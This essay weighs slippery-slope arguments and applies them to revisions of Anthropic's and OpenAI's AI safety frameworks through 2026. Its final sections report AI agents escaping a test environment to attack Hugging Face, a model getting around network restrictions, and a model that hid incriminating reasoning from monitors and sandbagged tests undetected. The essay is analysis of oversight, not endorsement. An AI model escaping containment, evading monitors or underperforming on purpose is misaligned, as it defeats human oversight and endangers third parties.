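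For most of that time the rule barely constrained scientists, because embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much beyond a week. Then in 2016 two teams, in Cambridge and New York, kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In May 2021 the society removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and said such research should proceed only with legal permission, broad public support and specialist review of each proposal. In a letter to *Nature*, the ethicists Josephine Johnston and Françoise Baylis and the lawyer Henry Greely called the lack of a new limit a grave omission.

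Supporters of firm lines can point out that the limit lasted nearly four decades and that scientists obeyed it when their work finally reached it, though sceptics can reply that the society abandoned it within five years of that first real test. Those five years are better evidence about AI thresholds, because these also impose little burden until a model comes near them.

The society relaxed its guideline in 2021, but the British statute did not change. When Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days in 2024, the extension still needed Parliament's agreement. Calling either proposal erosion assumes that research in the third and fourth weeks is bad, which people dispute. A slippery slope mechanism is still plausible, because scientists working within the old limit learned how to keep embryos alive for longer, and this made a later limit worth having.

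### Deaths in the Netherlands

The longest argument over whether a slope exists concerns Dutch euthanasia. Courts began to treat doctors leniently in 1973, the Supreme Court accepted a defence in 1984, and a law that took effect in 2002 set out the conditions. Opponents warned that ending lives at the patient's request would lead doctors to end lives without one. The Dutch government has paid for repeated surveys of doctors, based on samples of death certificates and with a promise of anonymity:

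| Year | Euthanasia, % of all deaths | Life ended without explicit request, % of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1995 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 2001 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 2005 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2010 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2015 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Opponents of euthanasia used to cite the 0.8%, around a thousand deaths a year, as proof of a slippery slope. The legal scholar Penney Lewis explained in 2007 why the figure proves nothing by itself. Showing a slope requires a baseline from before the change and a comparison with places that did not make the change. The Netherlands has no proper baseline, because the first survey came 17 years after the courts began to relax the rules. The available comparisons don't support the opponents, because surveys found higher rates of life-ending without explicit request in two places while euthanasia was illegal there. The rate was 3.5% of deaths in Australia in the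 mid-1990s and 3.2% in the Flemish part of Belgium in 1998.

The Dutch rate fell after 2002. Some critics reply that doctors may have switched to deep sedation until death, which the law does not count as euthanasia. They cite the share of patients sedated this way, which rose from 8% in 2005 to 18% in 2015. This is a fair reason to read the last column cautiously, though sedation relieves symptoms that doctors can't otherwise control and need not shorten life.

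The prediction that voluntary euthanasia itself would spread has proved more accurate. Reported cases rose from 1,882 in 2002 to 9,958 in 2024, when they made up nearly 6% of all deaths. Cases based on psychiatric illness rose from 2 in 2010 to 219 in 2024. An ageing population explains some of the increase in the total but not the increase in psychiatric cases. The main conditions in the law, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, hardly changed over this period, but doctors and patients applied them to more people. Whether that is a slide or the law working as intended depends on what one thinks of the later cases, so anyone who warns of a slippery slope has to say in advance which outcome would count as one.

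### From shuttles and students to a boardroom

None of these studies gives the colleagues a usable figure for the added probability of a move to 90%, but some should affect their confidence much more than others.

The experiments on cheating are probably the least relevant. A participant who takes money knowingly breaks a rule, whereas a board has the authority to change its rule and usually does so in writing. People are also less likely to miss a gradual change when they can compare two versions of a policy. They are more likely to miss changes in what the policy doesn't record, such as how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities. If Köbis is right about golden opportunities, the colleagues should also worry about a single large concession in the week before a launch, even at a company that has never made a small one.

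The findings of the category experiments carry over to thresholds defined in words. A reviewer deciding whether a model would "significantly help" a novice is in a similar position to the students classifying Finnish land, and will probably compare the model with the nearest one that earlier reviewers cleared. A numerical trigger such as 70% leaves less room for this, because 74% exceeds it regardless of earlier decisions. Comparison with past cases returns when the board discusses changing the number, because it must then judge what counts as a good enough reason. Board members have expertise and money at stake that the students lacked, and they argue with one another before deciding. Nobody has tested whether these conditions make the effect weaker or stronger.

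The *Challenger* case is the closest match in procedure, since both involve technical staff, commercial or political deadlines, formal reviews and waivers. It is most relevant to the colleagues' decision if the developer's case for 70% rests on the absence of accidents so far, and less so if the developer has evidence from novice trials, because NASA's reviewers never had comparable evidence that the joint was safe with eroded rings. The case also doesn't show how often such habits end badly.

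The colleagues could learn more from the company's own records than from any of this evidence. Suppose that over the past three years its teams made 40 requests for exceptions to safeguards, and managers granted half. If the teams that got an exception later asked for a larger one much more often than the teams that didn't, the colleagues would have both the baseline and the comparison that Lewis asked for. They would still need to check that the two groups of teams were similar to begin with, since managers may have favored pushier teams.

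## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026: erosion or correction

Outsiders can see how an AI company rewrites its published rules, but not how its managers answer requests for exceptions. Anthropic has the longest record of such changes. It issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before its main rivals had safety frameworks, and had published nine versions by July 2026. Critics think Anthropic weakened a promise as keeping it became inconvenient. Anthropic describes the changes as corrections to a policy it wrote when language models could do little more than chat.

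### Nine versions

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to match each stated level of capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that might substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. When it announced the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that if models improved faster than safeguards, it would have to stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up.

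The table follows the change log at the end of Anthropic's policy and adds one change the log omits, the wider escape clause in version 2.0. A change counts as looser if it relaxes a threshold or weakens the checks around one.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tighter |
| | Formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal critique and outside advice | Tighter |
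| | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided triggers more testing, no longer stronger safeguards | Looser |
| | Full assessments every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| | A general case that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Unclear |
| | Wider escape clause | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help moderately resourced states build weapons | Tighter |
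| | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to hold back a model until its safeguards are adequate; stronger security becomes advice to the whole industry | Looser |
| | Regular Risk Reports, a public Roadmap, and outside review in some cases | Tighter |
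| 3.1, April 2026 | Narrower definition of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research | Looser |
| | Anthropic states that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Neutral |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold not met if AI speeds up the work but overall progress stays level | Looser |
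| | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance | Looser |
| | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tighter |

Version 3.4 still seemed to be current on 12 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, reports that the newest item on the policy page that day was a risk report from August.

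Counting the rows does little to show whether the policy was eroded or corrected, because the rows differ so much in importance. Most of the changes that tightened the policy concern what Anthropic must write down or who checks it, while most of those that loosened it concern what Anthropic must do or when.

A footnote in version 2.0 greatly widened the policy's escape clause. Version 1.0 had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. The footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.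 An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards is much more likely than a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. The change log describes eleven changes in 2.0 but does not mention this one.

Another part of the 2024 record looks more like the process Vaughan described at NASA. Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0 on its page of policy updates. It had finished a round of tests three days late, and the new policy doubled the interval between rounds. It had replaced some of the specified tests, and the new policy clearly allowed this. It had not designed one set of tests to leave the required safety margin, and the new policy dropped the fixed margin. The company said it would change its practice instead of its rule only in the fourth case, where testers had left out some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

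Anthropic disclosed all four lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It may also be right that rushed quarterly tests were worse than careful tests every six months. But one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility, and a company could give the same reason for relaxing nearly any rule it finds hard to keep.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It withdrew the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, again saying that capabilities don't group naturally into levels, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds at each upgrade. The change log records both the withdrawal and the new commitment, but the update page mentions only the commitment. Two months later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protection. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety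 Commitments* reported that ASL-4 still had no full definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". After publication Anthropic added that the current version did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though it lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised.

Version 2.2's exclusion of insiders took effect eight days before that release. The company argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a method of defeating the filters was more likely than theft to cause this. This claim about the threat can be checked. The timing is harder to interpret. Staff may have relaxed the standard because they could not meet it, or they may have read it closely for the first time when they had to apply it.

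### What version 3.0 took out

In its notes on version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that the update maintained its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Sixteen months later, Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do in one column and what it thinks every developer should do in another. Protection against theft by well-resourced states, which the old policy would have required of Anthropic at the higher levels, is now in the second column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

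Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards, including the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The Roadmap sets goals for security and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), and Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot reach it. This wording directly addresses erosion, although "strive" still allows it.

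Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because capability levels had proved ambiguous, governments had done little, and the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of ambiguous evidence. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Advice to wait for better evidence is much less useful in these conditions.

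Ambiguity doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to remove the consequences, though. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. The old rule had worked, at least for ASL-3, and at a cost the company calls reasonable. Anthropic was disappointed in its hope of using clear thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but that disappointment is about other people's behaviour. The case for 3.0 therefore rests mostly on the third reason.

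Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that defines five levels of security against theft. RAND thought the highest level, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is good evidence against promising SL5 but weaker evidence against promising SL4, which is roughly what Anthropic recommends to the industry for AI that automates research.

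Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An open relaxation has an advantage over a hidden one because outsiders can see what was removed and object.

### A promise that could be rewritten

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and other critics there argued that people had relied on Anthropic's policy as a promise and then found that the company could revise it. Because of the pause the policy implied, someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, defended the company in public, or thought regulation less urgent. They could not take back those decisions when the policy changed in February 2026.

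Anthropic can correctly answer that it always called the policy a living document, and version 1.0 came with a procedure for changing it. But a company doesn't get much credit for a promise it is free to drop when keeping it becomes hard. Obsolete had asked in 2025, "what does a commitment mean if it can be walked back without public scrutiny?" The 2026 rewrite had plenty of scrutiny, and Anthropic dropped the commitment anyway. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to be released, so the board member conceded much of what the critics were saying by making the comparison.

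The two sides disagree about whether a firm developer would have made the same change, and how far outsiders should lower their trust depends on the answer.

Defenders of 3.0 included Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, and Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Part of their case is that the old thresholds gave everyone involved a reason to find that a model had not crossed them, because declaring one crossed could force the company to stop training. People could do this without lying. When the evidence is ambiguous, they can ask for another test, choose the stricter reading of a definition, or decide that a model falls just short. They argue that removing the automatic penalty makes it easier for the company to be candid.

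The incentive to relax a rule is real, and Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example suggests why a severe rule may fail if nobody expects its author to carry it out. But Anthropic activated ASL-3 under the old rules in May 2025 without being certain that its model required it. The temptation must therefore depend on how much a rule demands, since Anthropic could bear the burden of ASL-3 but could not have borne an open-ended halt.

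Removing the penalty also has a drawback, because a threshold that is easy to declare crossed may be easy to ignore. A company could address its incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed in other ways, such as letting someone else make that decision or attaching a smaller penalty that it would be willing to accept.

### Would stopping alone make things worse?

The defenders' other main argument is that a lone pause might not reduce the total risk. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, in words that Semafor quotes, that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." This is a causal chain like those in slippery slope arguments, and it runs as follows:

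1. Anthropic stops training until its safeguards are good enough.
2. Its rivals carry on.
3. They take the lead.
4. They are less careful than Anthropic would have been.
5. Anthropic loses the means to do safety research and to influence others.
6. The world is in more danger than if Anthropic had carried on.

The second step is plausible, since no company has promised to stop when another does. But Anthropic admits in its policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it has no example of rivals overtaking a developer that paused.

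The third depends on the length of the pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic might drop a place for a while if it paused for several weeks, but it would almost certainly lose the lead if it paused for two years to build defences against a hostile state's spies. So the argument is much stronger against the old policy's open-ended pause than against a short one.

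Anthropic fears that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but this doesn't follow from the first three steps. The next company in line would take the lead, and it might be about as careful as Anthropic. The argument needs evidence about that company, not about a reckless one further back.

The accounts contain evidence both for and against the fifth step. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. It could have kept a large safety team through a delay. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can pay for only if customers keep buying. Mowshowitz also takes Anthropic to be claiming in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it has AI do most of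 the work of building AI.

The chain also needs a baseline for the risk from rivals. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster if the company trains it on schedule and a 1% chance if it waits for better safeguards, while the rivals' models together have a 6% chance. Waiting lowers the total risk unless it raises the rivals' figure to 7% or more. The fact that 6% is more than 2% doesn't justify staying on schedule, because most of the 6% is there whatever Anthropic does. The company needs to estimate how much a pause would add to the rivals' figure, and it gives no such estimate in the policy.

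Even if each step is sound, "our competitors are doing it" could justify further steps without limit. Anthropic has set a partial limit by promising to keep the ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do. If the company relies heavily on the risk posed by others to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison publicly and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board.

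The critics need to show that each relaxation made the next one more likely. Their best evidence is that Anthropic has repeatedly given the same reason, that it could not specify part of its policy in advance. It said this about its tests in 2024, its next level of thresholds in 2025, and its future safeguards in 2026. This resembles the slide from one argument to the next that Rizzo and Whitman describe.

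But the changes may have had a common cause, rather than each one leading to the next. If the science of testing AI is as immature as Anthropic says, the company would have met the same difficulty each time even if it had refused the first change. Commercial pressure grew throughout the period and could also have produced the whole series. Nobody can check this by comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that kept version 1.0 of the policy.

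The changes after version 3.0 also did not all go in the same direction. The next substantial change to who makes decisions under the policy, in April 2026, gave the trust more power over outside reviews. Critics can reasonably infer from Anthropic's record that further relaxations are likely, but they have less evidence that the relaxations caused one another. The likelihood of further relaxations is enough for an outsider deciding how far to rely on the policy, but a board member voting on the next change also needs to know whether it would cause more of them.

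### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which do the same, faster than people can check them.

Under 3.4, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" progress at twice both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even more acceleration.

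A doubled pace means two years of progress in one. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold a year, counting both hardware and better methods, at double the pace it grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic had narrowed this definition twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to include a doubling of researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Anthropic wrote on its update page that this did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its change log. In July, version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress steady.

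METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But METR estimated that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Even so, the first distinction mattered, because the staff's estimate would have passed the threshold several times over under the reading that Anthropic ruled out in April.

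Under the narrower reading, the acceleration was extremely close to the threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report put it at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, a week after 3.4 took effect, was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not crossed it by then. By November others saw it differently, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that the threshold looked "already crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

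Anthropic disclosed its own finding in the filings for its share sale. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in them. In the 26 October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its reports on 5 November. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic later filed a third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, for an offering of 825 million shares.

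The day before the finding, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. This is consistent with the finding, which was about where the research is going rather than about a single model. Counting expectations makes the threshold stricter, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the work that caused it.

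The finding is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zinner notes that this evidence included forecasts for future models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

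The finding gives some support to the argument about perverse incentives. Once a declaration no longer forced Anthropic to stop, the company made one based on forecasts, before it thought any released model had qualified. Under the old policy, the same declaration could have halted its training. But there are other explanations. METR had just published an estimate of 1.9, and companies selling shares can face lawsuits if they mislead investors about known risks. In August, when the penalty was already gone but there was less outside pressure, Anthropic had judged the threshold "not crossed" at 1.97.

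Version 3.0 contributed to the outside pressure by introducing Risk Reports and encouraging outside review. An independent group was then able to disagree publicly with the company's reading of its own threshold, which nothing in version 1.0 had led to.

### What each version would have required

Version 2.2 already had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI research. It counted projections as well as observations, and measured the growth in effective training scale against the average for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its finding, so nobody outside can say for certain that the old threshold would have been met in the same month. If it had been, the two versions would have led to different obligations:

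| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | At least ASL-4, to stop states from stealing the model | Ambitious research on security; protection against states is advice to the industry | Began setting up computing systems that protect model weights better |
| Misaligned models | Probably a written case that the company has identified and reduced the risks | Alignment assessments and Risk Reports | Moved staff to alignment and promised further reports |
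| Safeguards not ready | No training or release without adequate safeguards | No delay except in two situations involving competitors | Delayed training its next model and paused general release of new advanced models |

Under 3.4, Anthropic must delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at this level have contained the risk, it must match them. The policy does not require a delay when rivals are close behind and nobody can show that they are careful. Anthropic thinks this situation is likely enough that it rewrote the policy because of it, but says only that it would "strongly consider" a delay.

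Some duties, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. If the company meets the threshold because of what it expects from future models, it is also unclear whether these duties apply to any existing model.

Version 2.2 would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic in November, however. The company had never fully defined ASL-4, so it would first have had to write the standard it then had to meet. It could also have used the escape clause, arguing that OpenAI, which was working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, was about to cross the same threshold with weaker protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and campaign for regulation. Or it could have rewritten the policy, as it had before. But under 2.2 the company would have had to choose one of these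 courses openly and give its reasons.

### Six weeks

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, announced that its co-founders had joined other public figures in a statement condemning the company. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it might escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also endorsed the statement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that the company's "safety commitments are not worth the blogs they are posted on". He called on Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for laws that would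 bind its competitors too.

The institute also accuses Anthropic of "removing key tripwires" for self-improving AI. Anthropic had kept the threshold itself and had just declared it met, so the accusation is inaccurate on that point. It is closer to the truth about the measures that meeting the threshold used to trigger. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, adds that Anthropic was advertising the same research to investors as a competitive advantage. His point doesn't refute the argument against pausing unilaterally, but it is a reason not to let Anthropic be the only judge of that argument.

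Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It had therefore delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models and adding a 14-day wait before researchers use a newly trained model to develop the next. According to Tahiti Infos, Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others.

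If Anthropic was really progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, the six-week delay gave up as much as eleven weeks of progress at that earlier pace, although research continues during the delay. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators, and the delay counts against that prediction. It also counts against the simplest version of the competition argument, since Anthropic acted alone, with rivals a few months away, and evidently considered the risk acceptable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares rose by 15.9% that day. One day's trading proves little, especially for such a new stock, but investors didn't obviously treat the delay as a disaster.

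The delay makes it harder to call the whole history erosion. In October 2024, people would probably have rejected an open proposal to abandon the commitment to hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate, since Anthropic was still advertising that it had preserved that commitment. It is less clear that the commitment now has little effect on decisions. Safety affected the company's decisions in November, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and nothing in 3.4 clearly required it, so a company with no pause commitment could have done the same.

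Other parts of the record are easier to defend as corrections. The change to half-yearly testing and the distinction between productivity and progress both had sensible reasons, and the new reports give outsiders more to challenge than they had in 2023. The policy now does more to reveal dangers but less to make the company act on them. Amodei seems to want that compulsion to come from elsewhere, because in the same essay he called for laws that would block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards, a rule similar to one in Anthropic's own policy until February.

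Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. The old policy required Anthropic to write down a standard in advance, so outsiders could have asked whether the company had met it. Amodei has published no such standard for the delay.

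## Other developers and lawmakers: whether weakening spreads or reverses

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worried that the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the risk reports and public goals that Anthropic offered in exchange. Eleven companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and many had modeled theirs on its policy.

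If relaxation spreads in this way, other developers should have loosened their frameworks after February 2026, for reasons connected with Anthropic's framework. If relaxations also last, no developer should have restored what it gave up. OpenAI has the fullest record for checking both predictions. Its first relaxations came well before Anthropic's version 3.0.

### What OpenAI loosened in 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked how good its models were at persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. It had decided to track only measurable capabilities that could plausibly cause new kinds of severe harm, and whose damage would be immediate or irreparable. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so the company left it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. It also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks and models' ability to copy themselves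 and survive, and made them research topics with no fixed thresholds. But it expanded the framework too, giving AI self-improvement its own tracked category and starting to study whether models deliberately underperform on tests.

The same revision added OpenAI's escape clause, six months after Anthropic had widened its own. Developers do read each other's frameworks. In a footnote, OpenAI credits Anthropic for the format of its internal reports and Meta for some of its criteria for choosing what to track. It credits no one for the escape clause, which is narrower than Anthropic's because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than those of the rival it is responding to.

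That condition keeps two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but it lets the least careful company determine how far the others can lower theirs. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 5. OpenAI could then drop to 6. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by dropping further, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. But if a third company released a dangerous model at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2, provided it judged that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

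OpenAI did not invoke the escape clause in any of its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September 2026. But rivals' behaviour can also affect its decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can do this without meeting the clause's three conditions, one of which is a public acknowledgement.

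### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company of skipping safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, which OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out long tasks without direction. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

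OpenAI's framework lists risks and requirements in neighbouring columns. The requirements column calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The autonomy condition appears only in the risk column. This layout supports the Midas Project's reading, although OpenAI could reasonably argue that a requirement should apply only where its risk exists.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI relaxed a threshold another way, by reading an exception into it after a model had crossed it. But *Fortune* reported the allegation two weeks before Anthropic issued version 3.0, so OpenAI can't have been following Anthropic's lead.

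### Astra at the Critical level

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Nobody disputes that senior staff now handle these subjects separately, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call them a team.

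A company can weaken a framework without changing its text by weakening the people who apply it. Volokh thinks this is one of the ways a first step can make the next one easier. If the reorganisation had done this, OpenAI's decisions over the next few months should have become laxer, but most became stricter.

When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra on 7 August, it paused the work that did not meet its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. The framework's wording is stronger. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls for that level.

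On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks were still paused.

This may not have been a breach. In August OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was at the Critical level, and the duty to halt ends once the company has specified a standard. On 1 September OpenAI said the safeguards had to stop attackers from using Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and to catch and contain any unauthorised action by the model itself. That may count as the missing standard, but OpenAI published it on the same day that it placed Astra at Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but had not done so by mid-August.

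Anthropic had likewise put off finishing its ASL-4 standard until it might need one. A company that writes a standard while a valuable model waits for approval is under pressure to write one that the model can pass. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave in to that pressure, because OpenAI published no earlier version for comparison.

Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and its release. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described the threshold as theoretical until then. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The new monitoring also took extra computing power.

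Some safeguards also improved. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also ran tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

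When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, however, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at keeping incriminating information out of the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI saw this mainly when it told the model to hide, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the first model to need Critical safeguards could sometimes defeat one part of them, the monitoring, and OpenAI itself judged the combination good enough.

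### From September to November

On 20 September a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave up more this time than when it delayed the first Astra, because it dropped a planned product.

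OpenAI then began to turn these decisions into a procedure. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the framework that would turn the new practices into rules was unfinished.

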